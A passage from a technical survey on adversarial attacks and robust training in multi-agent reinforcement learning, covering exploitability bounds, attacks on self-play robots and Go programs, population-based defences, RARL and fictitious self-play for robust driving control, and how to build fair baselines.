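| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.40 |

An attack that stops after 100 matches will usually yield a score of 0.1, and its learning curve will have been flat for most of that time. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that the attacker has found every weakness. Running five attackers with different random seeds, for 100 matches each, raises the chance that at least one finds the larger weakness from 13 to about 50 per cent. The best attacker's score gives the bound, since averaging in the scores of the failed attackers only loosens it. The tester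 should then measure the best attacker again in new games, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Anyone who claims that an agent withstood an attack should report the attacker's algorithm, settings, number of seeds and learning curve, along with its training budget, preferably as a share of the agent's. If the curve was still rising when training stopped, the bound on exploitability is probably too low. The curve also shows how hard the agent was to beat, which exploitability does not measure. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but an attacker needs far more training to beat the strong one.

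### Attacks on robots trained by self-play

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained for competitive games. The robots had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, so they had already faced varied opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of its victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. They trained five attackers per victim, each with a different random seed, and kept the best one.

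In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line. The original blocker won 47 per cent of games, and the attacker that replaced it won 86 per cent. The attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

This trick doesn't work in sumo, where a player who falls loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of the three victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. But against the other two, the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

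To test whether the attacker in You Shall Not Pass was winning by confusing the runner, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99 per cent of games, but blinding the runner raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the attacker's success, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

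Four-legged robots were much harder to attack than humanoids in the same sumo game. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes, 15 instead of 24. The extra legs probably also make the victim harder to topple.

Further training against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to around 10 per cent, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced the forgetting, although the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games, about ten percentage points more than before. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on each runner, the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the extra training seems to have removed the confusion but left other weaknesses.

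### Training against a population

If training against one extra opponent fixes one weakness, training against many might fix most of them. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) trained agents against up to 80 opponents. These opponents start from different random weights and keep learning, whereas the opponents in FSP are frozen policies from different stages of training.

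Each agent trained for 25 million steps, and the attackers for up to 50 million. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players try to hit each other with a light beam, attackers on average overtook agents trained by self-play in under 15 million steps. They needed almost twice as many steps to overtake agents trained with 80 opponents. Each of those opponents trained for as long as the agent did, so this defence took 81 times as much training as the agent alone.

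The learning curves make the comparison less clear. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while attacks on self-play agents became less effective after about 20 million steps. The self-play agents were frozen, so this decline happened because the attackers' training failed, though final scores alone would have made self-play look safer. The attacker's best checkpoint therefore gives a better bound than its last one.

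In Simple Push, a simple continuous-control game, training against two opponents protected the agent as well as training against 16, probably because the game allows only a few broad strategies. The attack didn't work at all on the original game. It succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for messages that have no effect on play, which the attacker could use to confuse its victim.

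### PATROL and its proof

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a much smaller population of two policies per player. Each policy trained with PPO against whichever stored opponent was hardest for it at the time, and the program kept the strongest policy for each player at the end. Training took about 1.8 times as long as self-play.

Guo and colleagues compared PATROL with fictitious play only in seven toy games, because they considered fictitious play impractical for larger ones. PATROL reached the listed equilibrium in all 14 cases (two players in each game), while fictitious play and three forms of self-play each settled on a fixed strategy in at most 5. This is weak evidence against fictitious play, because one of the games is matching pennies, where Robinson's theorem guarantees that average play converges to equilibrium. Guo and colleagues therefore probably used the latest response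 as the "final policy" instead of the average, or ran fictitious play too briefly.

Another toy game has the payoff

$$f(x,y) = x^3 - 9x^2 - 2x^3y^2,$$

which the first player tries to make small by choosing $x$ and the second tries to make large by choosing $y$, both between −50 and 50. At the listed equilibrium, $x=6$ and $y=0$, the payoff is −108. But the first player could switch to $x=-50$ and get −147,500, so this is only a local equilibrium. PATROL's success there was convergence to a highly exploitable point.

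In six larger games, Guo and colleagues used both cross-play and learned attackers. The table shows how often each method's policies beat the self-play policy in the opposite role, averaged over four runs.

| Game | PATROL as player 1 | Self-play as player 1 | PATROL as player 2 | Self-play as player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 42% | 18% | 86% | 82% |
| Kick and Defend | 85% | 45% | 51% | 54% |
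| Sumo, humanoid | 55% | 44% | 80% | 79% |
| Sumo, four-legged | 54% | 42% | 40% | 28% |
| Pong | 52% | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| StarCraft II | 76% | 50% | 74% | 50% |

Learned attackers also won less often against PATROL agents than against self-play agents, except in four-legged sumo, where there was no clear difference. On average, they did worse against each PATROL policy than its own training partner did. Guo and colleagues take this as support for their guarantee, but it also means that the attackers were weaker than an opponent the researchers already had. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's second player beat its first player in 76 per cent of games, a higher win rate than the average attacker's. Starting the attack from the training partner's policy would have been a harder test.

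The convergence proof doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will withstand an attacker either. It assumes a smooth payoff function, a bounded learning rate and an accurate estimate of the payoffs. More importantly, it assumes a population large enough that the hardest stored opponent is a true best response, but the experiments had two policies per player. The proof also uses an inequality that holds when each player's payoff is concave in their own policy, although Guo and colleagues present the theorem as covering games without this property. The proof doesn't extend to turn-based games such as poker and Go.

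### Putting the attacker inside the training loop

A more direct approach is to train the agent to lower its measured exploitability. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) does this for games with continuous actions, where finding an exact best response is often intractable. In one version, a neural network takes the players' current strategies and outputs a candidate best response for each player. The network learns to raise the estimated exploitability while the strategies change to lower it. The other version keeps ten candidate responses per player. Better candidates get more weight in training, but all of them keep learning, so one with little weight can still become useful later.

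Suppose one player chooses a number $x$, the other chooses $y$, and the first receives $xy$ from the second. The second player wants $y$ to be negative when $x$ is positive, and positive when $x$ is negative. A single attacker that adapts gradually has to relearn its answer whenever $x$ changes sign, and the strategies circle the equilibrium at zero. A response network can represent both answers. Both versions of the method outperformed earlier methods on a range of continuous games. But training won't remove a weakness that the built-in attacker misses, so the finished agent still needs testing by a new attacker.

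Including an attacker in the training loop can also make it safer to stop early. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with three strategies in which one round of PSRO raises the two players' total exploitability from 2 to 4. In the paper's alternative, the mixture of strategies in the pool adapts to an opponent from outside the pool that keeps learning to exploit it. In the example, the best such mixture plays the first strategy two thirds of the time and the second one third, which lowers the total to 4/3.

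### Go programs and newer attacks

An attacker beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although KataGo trains by self-play and plays Go far better than any human. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because it has no hidden information and plain self-play converges in theory in such games. Samvelyan notes that amateurs can easily beat the attacker. The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the attacker captures it.

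Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developer's own, which added positions from known attacks to the program's training. The second was the nine rounds of attack and defence described earlier. The third was to train a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network. The table includes the amount of search because a program that searches more before each move is usually harder to beat.

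| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

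KataGo is already superhuman at 64 search steps, so even the attacks at 512 steps beat a very strong player. The defences made attacks harder, and the sharp drop in the new attacker's success at 4,096 steps is a real improvement. But defending against a known attack took much less computation than finding the next one, and over the nine rounds the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defenders.

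The transformer result makes it unlikely that the older network design caused the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead. They suggest that a population method such as PSRO might discover the ring attack by itself and train the agent to resist it. Their experiments did not test this, so they do not show whether fictitious self-play would have protected KataGo.

Finding an agent's weaknesses with less compute could help with both attack and defence. Samvelyan's MADRID searches directly for game situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an attacker, and keeps a varied collection of them.

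Other recent work attacks agents in games other than two-player zero-sum ones, where the scores are harder to interpret. In a cooperative game, an attacker can ruin the result just by refusing to do its part. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) limits the attacker to behaviour that would make sense with some partner. One agent scored 240 with its training partner but only 4.6 with such an attacker, because it relied on the two always passing each other clockwise, and they blocked each other's way.

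Extra players cause further problems. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), victims retrained against three attackers failed to converge and got worse at their normal task. PATROL was an effective defence only with one victim and one attacker in a zero-sum game.

An attacker can also have powers that no opponent in the game has, like the one in *When Actions Disappear* that removes legal actions. In a Leduc game with ten cards, this attacker lowered an NFSP agent's average score from −0.13 to −1.89, compared with −0.89 when actions were removed at random. Such a score isn't a lower bound on exploitability in the original game, because the attacker has changed the rules. The score also depends on what the attacker can see. In ordinary Leduc, the victim's score fell to −2.30 against an attacker that knew its private card and to −1.71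 against one that saw only public information.

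## Training against disturbances to the environment

An attacker with powers that no opponent has, like the one that removes legal actions, can also be useful during training, especially in tasks that have no opponent. For example, a car changing lanes on an empty road has to cope with gusts, imprecise steering and differences between the simulator and the real vehicle. A designer can put these disturbances under the control of a second agent that tries to make the car fail. This turns the task into a two-player game, so fictitious self-play can be applied to it.

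### The protagonist and the adversary

The protagonist is the agent that should become robust, and the adversary produces the disturbances. At each time step $k$, the simulator computes the next state as

$$x_{k+1} = \hat f(x_k,u_k) + h(x_k,u_k,d_k), \qquad |d_k| \le d_{\max},$$

where $x_k$ is the current state, $u_k$ is the protagonist's control input, $\hat f$ is an approximate model of the system, and $h$ is the effect of the adversary's disturbance $d_k$. The protagonist gets the normal reward for the task. In the standard version, the adversary gets the negative of that reward, so the game is zero-sum.

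*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) lists forces on the simulated body, noise added to the agent's actions, and periodic takeovers of the controls as possible disturbances. The adversary can also change the system's state directly or alter a physical property such as friction.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the best-known training method for this game, usually called RARL. The method is based on the idea that many simulator errors act like extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles a force at the robot's feet that opposes its motion. A robot that can withstand well-chosen forces may therefore cope with an unfamiliar floor.

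RARL repeats two steps:

1. Freeze the adversary and update the protagonist several times to raise the reward.
2. Freeze the protagonist and update the adversary several times to lower the reward.

Each side always trains against the other's latest version, so RARL is plain self-play between two different kinds of player. The adversary can find quite clever attacks. In a task where a moving cart balances a pole, it learned to push a tilted pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling.

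In the original experiments, policies trained with RARL coped better with changes in mass and friction than policies trained the ordinary way. RARL sometimes helped even without any disturbance. On a simulated two-legged walker, the best RARL policy scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinary one. RARL was slightly worse on two of the five tasks.

### Why facing only the latest attack is risky

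*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot can learn to lean north. It may then fall over when the wind stops or changes direction.

Suppose the robot can also brace itself, which is slower but works in either wind. With some made-up payoffs, the game looks like this:

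| Robot's choice | North wind | South wind | Even mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lean south | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If both sides learn exact best responses, a robot trained with RARL never learns to brace, because leaning is always the best response to the latest attack. The robot leans north, the adversary switches to a south wind, the robot leans south, and so on.

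FSP changes only the opponent in each step. The protagonist trains against the adversary's average strategy, and the adversary trains against the protagonist's. (In standard NFSP, each side also meets the other's latest best response in a small share of games.) Once the average contains equal amounts of north and south wind, leaning scores 0 and bracing scores 0.5, so the robot learns to brace. A defence that works against only one attack loses value once the average includes others, which should prevent overfitting to the latest attack.

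A checkpoint pool represents this average better than a single network with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) output. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that such a network can't represent a steady wind that may come from either side. A narrow distribution makes the wind predictable, and a wide one centred on zero produces gusts that largely cancel out.

Their experiments support training against several adversaries. They trained protagonists against one, three or five adversaries, which could alter each of the protagonist's actions by up to a quarter of the maximum action. A protagonist trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists trained against three generally did well against adversaries from other runs too. The next table shows average rewards over ten training runs on eight unfamiliar tests, which gave some parts of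 the robot's body high friction and others low friction.

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random friction and mass | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

The gain from extra adversaries was large for the one-legged hopper, moderate for the half-cheetah and negligible for the four-legged ant. This is only indirect evidence for FSP, because all the adversaries kept learning throughout, whereas FSP uses past versions of one adversary. Simply randomising friction and mass did better on two of the three robots (last row), which is another reason for caution.

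### The lane-changing experiment

In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) compared RARL and NFSP on a driving task. A simulated car starts in the middle of a straight three-lane road at 10 metres per second and has to reach or stay in a randomly assigned lane. There is no other traffic, so a "collision" means leaving the road. Each run lasts up to 10 seconds, in steps of 0.05 seconds.

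The protagonist controls acceleration, up to 3 m/s² in either direction, and steering, up to 20 degrees. The adversary adds an error to each, limited to 20 per cent of those maximums, or 0.6 m/s² and 4 degrees. The protagonist's reward favours speed, gentle control and staying near the centre of the target lane. The protagonist loses 5 points if it leaves the road, and the run ends.

Ma and colleagues saw three problems when they trained with the purely opposed, zero-sum reward:

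- **Predictable attacks.** A bigger error nearly always does more damage, so the adversary kept choosing the maximum. The protagonist overfitted to this and coped poorly with other disturbances.
- **Over-caution.** A protagonist that always expects the worst drives too conservatively.
- **Early collapse.** The adversary could overwhelm a protagonist that had barely learned to drive. The protagonist then got stuck with a poor policy and did not recover.

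The early collapse happens partly because the adversary has the easier task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* notes that in systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful attack is easier than learning stable control. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this collapse in a simulated walker, which spent much of its training under RARL slumped and nearly motionless, a state in which it could learn little about walking.

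### Paying the adversary to hold back

Ma and colleagues' solution was a semi-competitive reward. If $r_1$ is the protagonist's reward, the adversary receives

$$r_2 = -r_1 + r_c,$$

where $r_c$ includes 3 points per time step for keeping the acceleration error below its limit and another 3 for the steering error. They tried several sizes of bonus, and 3 worked best.

The bonus for small errors is meant to make the difficulty rise with the protagonist's ability. A weak protagonist fails under both small and large errors, so the adversary does better to use small ones and collect the bonus. As the protagonist improves, small errors no longer make it fail, and the adversary gains more from using larger ones than it loses by giving up the bonus.

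The adversary draws its errors from a Gaussian distribution, so it has to keep its mean error well below the limit to collect the bonus reliably. If the steering error has a mean of 4 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree, half the draws reach the limit and the average bonus is 1.5 points. With a mean of 2 degrees, the average bonus is about 2.9 points. The bonus would hardly restrain a deterministic adversary, which could earn it in full with an error at 99 per cent of the limit.

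The bonus also changes how much the adversary gains from a crash. In the zero-sum version, forcing a well-driven car off the road ends a run in which the adversary would otherwise keep losing points. With the bonus, an adversary that stays below both limits earns $6-r_1$ per step, which is at least 2.5 points because $r_1$ can't exceed 3.5. A crash earns at most 11 points, including the bonus for that step, and then the run ends. If at least five steps remain, the adversary earns more by keeping the car on the road and making it drive badly. Ma and colleagues describe the aim as causing failures with the smallest possible disturbance, but their reward seems to discourage most crashes. This may help explain why training no longer collapsed, since the protagonist gets long runs to learn from.

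### What the driving tests found

Ma and colleagues trained one policy with ordinary reinforcement learning and no disturbances, and four with an adversary, one for each combination of method (RARL or NFSP) and reward (zero-sum or semi-competitive). They started the four adversarial policies from a partly trained driver. They tested each of the five policies in 500 runs per condition, measuring the collision rate and the average reward without the collision penalty. A 10-second run can earn at most 700 points.

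| Test | NFSP with the semi-competitive reward | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed random errors | No collisions, and the highest reward when the variance was high | Ordinary training was nearly as safe, but its reward fell fastest |
| New adversary trained against the frozen policy | No collisions, with a reward of about 400 | Ordinary training began well but got much worse as the adversary learned, and RARL earned similar rewards |
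| Steering can change by at most 4.5 degrees per step, with random errors | Safer than ordinary training, with slightly less reward | Many adversarially trained policies were less safe than ordinary training |
| Altered axle distances, with random errors | Safer than ordinary training, with slightly less reward | Many adversarially trained policies were no better than ordinary training |

Only NFSP with the semi-competitive reward did well overall. Zero-sum NFSP and both versions of RARL were often worse than ordinary training, in both safety and reward. So neither averaging over past attacks nor the bonus was enough by itself. Ma and colleagues think the other methods settled on poor equilibria because the adversary became too strong for the protagonist to recover, while combining the two let both sides change more gradually.

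The random errors in the first test came from a Pareto distribution whose shape parameter $\beta$ ran from 1 to 10. Ma and colleagues describe a larger $\beta$ as giving a heavier tail, but it gives a lighter one. If a sampled value of 1 corresponds to the training limit, the median error falls from twice the limit at $\beta=1$ to 1.07 times the limit at $\beta=10$. When $\beta$ is near 10, the test therefore mostly measures how the car handles constant errors near the limit rather than rare extreme ones.

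The new adversary was tested against the protagonist's best response in NFSP, not its average strategy. The convergence theorem for fictitious play covers only the average strategy, so the good result is not evidence about the policy that the theorem covers. As in any test with a learned attacker, a better attacker might still have succeeded. If the test is repeated, it would be better to give the new adversary the purely opposed reward, because the bonus could make it avoid crashes.

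In the axle test, the distance from the car's centre of mass to each axle varied from 0.5 to 2.5 metres. The paper gives the training value as 1.5 metres in one place and 1 metre in another. The test covers shorter and longer cars equally if the training value was 1.5 metres, but mostly longer cars if it was 1 metre.

The study trained only one network per method, so some of the differences between methods could be due to luck in training. A network that had no collisions in 500 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. The last two tests imitate features of a real test vehicle, but all the driving was in simulation.

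### What happens to the guarantee

With the bonus, the two rewards no longer add up to zero, so the convergence theorem for zero-sum games does not cover the semi-competitive game. In a game with a single move, the bonus would depend only on the adversary's own choice, so subtracting it from the protagonist's reward would make the game zero-sum again without changing either side's best responses. This fix doesn't work in the driving task because the total bonus also depends on how long the protagonist keeps the car on the road.

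Even in the single-move game, the guarantee would be weaker, because the protagonist would be optimising against an adversary that is penalised for full-strength disturbances. The protagonist's guaranteed score against those disturbances could therefore be lower than in the original zero-sum game.

Another way to restrain the adversary is to reward it for the protagonist's regret, the gap between the best possible score under a disturbance and the protagonist's actual score. If an error is so large that no driver could stay on the road, the best possible score is as bad as the protagonist's, and the adversary gains nothing. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) explains that this game is still zero-sum, with regret as the payoff. The best possible score is usually unknown, so most methods only approximate it. Protecting against the highest regret also does not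 ensure good performance under common conditions, where two policies with the same worst-case regret can differ a lot.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, estimate the best possible score by training a third agent under the current disturbances. Their adversary receives

$$-\alpha R + (1-\alpha)V^*,$$

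where $R$ is the protagonist's total reward and $V^*$ is the estimated best. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the purely opposed game, and $\alpha=0.5$ rewards regret. Lower values favour disturbances that a good policy can handle. The third agent adds to the training cost, but the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which disturbances are too strong.

Some designers drop the zero-sum reward to make the adversary focus on dangerous events. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the adversary its own goal of causing safety-critical situations, instead of simply lowering the driver's reward.

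### Choosing what the adversary may change

The adversary should be able to reproduce the disturbances that matter when the agent is used. An adversary that can only add errors to the controls can't imitate every change in physics. In the driving simulator, lengthening both axle distances from 1.5 to 2.5 metres makes the car turn about 40 per cent less sharply for the same steering angle. At an angle of 5 degrees, this is like a steering error of 2 degrees, which is within the adversary's limit of 4 degrees. At 20 degrees, it is like an error of about 8 degrees, which the adversary couldn't have produced.

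Knowledge of the system helps in choosing which forces the adversary can apply. In RARL's hopper task, the adversary pushed on the robot's foot, where contact with the ground is hard to model. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that carefully chosen forces like this are why RARL did better in its original experiments than training against a single adversary did in theirs.

If the adversary adds to the protagonist's actions, the program should limit the two actions separately, as Vinitsky and colleagues did. If, for example, each motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and the program limits only the sum, a protagonist that outputs 1 can cancel any upward push, because the excess is cut off. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) describes an alternative, which is to blend the actions with fixed weights of, say, 0.9 for the protagonist and 0.1 for the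 adversary.

### Choosing how strong it may be

The limit on the disturbance determines how cautious the protagonist becomes. Training with a limit of zero is ordinary reinforcement learning, while a limit that allows a strong enough adversary can make the task impossible. A sensible first choice is the largest disturbance that users expect in practice. The limit can also start lower and rise during training, so that the protagonist learns the basic task first.

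*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) gives both players a bonus for randomness to keep them from concentrating on a single best action. Wu and colleagues instead reduce the adversary's reward when the protagonist is already in a risky state, such as about to fall. On the walker task, this gave higher and steadier scores than ignoring risk, while encouraging stronger attacks in risky states badly disrupted training.

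*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) rewards the adversary for the damage it causes divided by the squared size of its disturbance. An adversary that doubles its force therefore gains only if the damage more than quadruples. Lee and Lee tested the method on simulated pendulums over 20 training runs, with a constant sideways force in place of the adversary. In a difficult task with two linked poles, the poles fell in 8 per cent of runs with their controller at a force of 4, compared with 54 to 100 per cent for RARL and four other methods. On an easier task with one pole, RARL was slightly better under the strongest force. Restraining the adversary therefore seems to matter most when a mistake is hard to recover from.

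Lee and Lee also trained a controller with random forces and no adversary. On the two-pole task, it did better than RARL at forces up to 2. Random disturbances are much easier to set up than a second learning agent, so any project that trains an adversary should compare it with random disturbances.

The test should also include disturbances above the training limit. Lee and Lee's adversary could push with a force of at most 5. At a force of 6, their controller fell in 78 per cent of runs, so its robustness did not extend far beyond its training range.

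### Choosing how often the two sides alternate

Long training phases bring each side closer to a best response, but they also let it specialise against a fixed opponent. Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that this can make RARL fail even in a system whose state is a single number. They used exact gradients, so noise in learning did not cause the failure.

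The protagonist in this system tries to keep the state near zero, and its cost falls when the adversary uses effort. Each side made 100 updates before the other took its turn. The adversary first learned a strong attack whose force grew with the state. While this attack was frozen, the protagonist could keep lowering its cost by letting the state grow, because the adversary then used ever more effort. Continued training therefore pushed the controller towards instability.

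Zhang and colleagues proved that a different schedule works for linear systems, in which the adversary trains until it finds its best response and the protagonist then takes one small step. The protagonist must start with a policy that already keeps the system stable under the worst-case disturbance. RARL failed from one starting policy that was stable only without disturbances. With a suitable start, alternating single updates also worked well in their simulations, but they have no proof for that schedule.

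These results don't carry over directly to neural networks or to FSP, where the frozen opponent is an average instead of a single attack. But they suggest starting from a competent protagonist and keeping its updates small. Ma and colleagues used five updates per side in each round, and Lee and Lee switched sides every 10 episodes when they ran RARL. Some newer systems, such as the one in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), have separate settings for how often each side updates, so a user can slow down whichever side is gaining an advantage instead of weakening the adversary's disturbances.

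## Fictitious self-play as a baseline in robustness experiments

Researchers who propose a new way to train against disturbances sometimes compare it with both RARL and fictitious self-play (FSP). FSP is an attractive baseline because it has a convergence theorem. It also differs from RARL in one main component, the adversary's average strategy, so comparing the two should show what averaging adds. FSP performed best in the 2018 lane-changing experiment by Ma and colleagues. A method that beats FSP therefore appears to have beaten a strong baseline.

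Whether a new method really improves on FSP depends on how carefully the researchers set up the baseline. Rudolph and colleagues point out that tuning a baseline is expensive, and that researchers have little incentive to report strong results for a method they want to beat. They were writing about PPO, which they think has often been a "sacrificial baseline" for methods such as NFSP. The same can happen to FSP when it is the older method in the comparison.

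### An attack that needs no trained adversary

Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared FSP with a method that has no second agent. The protagonist learns with PPO, which trains one network to choose actions and another, called the critic, to estimate the total future reward from the current situation. To attack the protagonist, the method finds the small change to the situation that would most lower the critic's estimate and makes that change in the simulator.

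If $x$ is the agent's observation and $V(x)$ is the critic's estimate, the attack computes

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla V(x)}{\lVert \nabla V(x)\rVert}.$$

The gradient $\nabla V(x)$ points in the direction that raises the estimate fastest, so the attack moves the opposite way. Dividing by the gradient's length gives every disturbance the same size, $\varepsilon$. Suppose the observation is two numbers, and the estimate rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 4 per unit of the second. The gradient then has length 5. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the attack lowers the first number by 0.03 and the second by 0.04, and the estimate falls by about 0.25.

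The program then puts the simulator into a state that would produce the observation $x'$. For example, if a closer car ahead would lower the estimate, the program moves that car closer. This requires a simulator with an editable state, but only during training.

Changing the real situation was important. When Schott and colleagues changed only what the agent saw, the critic-based attack didn't help, because the agent learned that dangerous-looking situations were harmless. But when the program changed the real situation to attack the network that chooses actions, making its preferred action less likely, that didn't help either. This attack often produced situations that were unexpected but not difficult.

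### The highway and Flappy Bird results

In the highway task, the agent drives on a four-lane road and tries to go as fast as possible without colliding. It can change lanes, speed up or slow down by 5 metres per second, or do nothing. The disturbances change the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The agents trained in light traffic, and the final test doubled the traffic density. In Flappy Bird, the agent guides a bird through gaps between obstacles by choosing when to flap. The disturbances move the obstacles up or down, and the hardest test reduced the gap from 150 to 100.

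All agents started from a protagonist that had already trained for a million steps without attacks. They then received the following training:

| Method | Adversary's steps | Protagonist's steps | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 2 million | – |
| Critic-based attack | none | 2 million | – |
| RARL | 1 million | 1 million | Adversary first, then protagonist |
| FSP, main version | 1 million | 1 million | Adversary first, then protagonist |
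| FSP, alternating version | 1 million | 1 million | Turns of 10,000 steps |

Schott and colleagues trained five agents per method with different random seeds and tested each in 200 runs. They also trained agents directly in the harder test conditions, as a reference.

FSP beat RARL on the highway, but the critic-based method beat both. Although the critic-based agents had never trained in dense traffic, they did as well there as the reference agents, or slightly better. FSP and the critic-based method performed about equally well in light traffic, but the critic-based method's lead grew as traffic increased. The pattern was similar in Flappy Bird, where the critic-based agents were significantly better than all the others, including the reference agents, at the smallest gap.

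In the driving study, FSP improved when the adversary's reward became partly cooperative. The adversary received $\alpha R_c - (1-\alpha)R_p$, where $R_p$ is the protagonist's reward and $R_c$ rewards small disturbances. In dense traffic, the agent drove 1,600 metres with $\alpha = 0$ and 2,000 metres with the best setting, $\alpha = 0.2$, which was still significantly less than with the critic-based method.

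Attacks on the original, undefended agent suggest one reason for the difference. The critic-based attack did more damage than the trained adversaries when disturbances were small, probably because the adversaries had trouble detecting the effect of a small disturbance among the random variations in traffic. The trained adversaries did more damage when disturbances were large, because they had learned to plan several steps ahead. The critic-based method worked best at a disturbance size of 0.05, and FSP at 0.1.

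### How good was the baseline?

The main FSP version was barely fictitious play, because its adversary trained only once, against the original protagonist. The protagonist then trained against the frozen adversary. The adversary's average therefore covered only the stages of a single training run, and the adversary never trained against the protagonist's new defence.

The earlier example of a robot in the wind shows why this could be a problem. If the robot starts out leaning north, the adversary learns to send a south wind. Suppose that the adversary's average strategy, which includes its early experiments, sends a south wind 80 per cent of the time. Leaning south then earns the robot 0.6 on average and bracing earns 0.5, so it learns to lean south. Training ends there, and a north wind will still knock the robot over. A second turn for the adversary would have exposed this weakness.

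RARL also gave each side only one turn. FSP's better result therefore suggests that it helps to train against earlier versions of an adversary as well as the final one. It is much weaker evidence about the value of responding to a long series of attacks.

The alternating version, with 100 turns per side, was closer to fictitious play but did worse. Schott and colleagues attribute this to its weaker adversary, which is plausible because 10,000 steps may be too few to get near a best response. The result also means that adding turns doesn't automatically improve the baseline.

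The critic-based method also gave its protagonist twice as much training as FSP did. Both methods used the same total number of steps, so the comparison is fair for a user with a fixed amount of simulation, but it doesn't show which disturbances improve the protagonist more per training step. The learning curves suggest that the extra training doesn't explain the whole gap, because the critic-based agents improved dramatically once the attacks began, while agents trained with either version of FSP improved only slightly over a much longer period.

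Another limitation is that the test measured something the theorem for fictitious play doesn't cover. The adversary could move cars but not add any, so the game didn't include dense traffic. The protagonist was also a single PPO network, with no average strategy. And nobody trained new attackers against the finished agents, so the experiment gives little evidence of how exploitable they are.

The protagonist had five possible actions in one task and two in the other, so the results are not direct evidence about continuous control, where an agent chooses a steering angle or a set of joint torques.

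### What a fair comparison needs

A fairer FSP baseline would meet these conditions:

- **Both sides take repeated turns, each long enough to learn something.** *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, a driving method from 2026, alternates agent and adversary training over many rounds to avoid overfitting to fixed attacks. A useful check is whether the adversary's score has levelled off by the end of a turn.
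- **The comparison uses two budgets.** In the highway task, one FSP run should use 2 million steps in total. Another should give the protagonist 2 million steps, which means 4 million in total if the adversary gets the same amount. If FSP loses only the first comparison, its disturbances are useful but expensive.
- **Researchers tune the disturbance size for each method, without using the final test.** Schott and colleagues did tune it separately, but they chose the size that worked best in dense traffic, which was supposed to be unknown during training. They could have tuned it at 1.5 times the original density and kept double density for the test.
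- **The paper states which policy it tests.** This could be the protagonist's latest policy, an imitation network or a random draw from a checkpoint pool.

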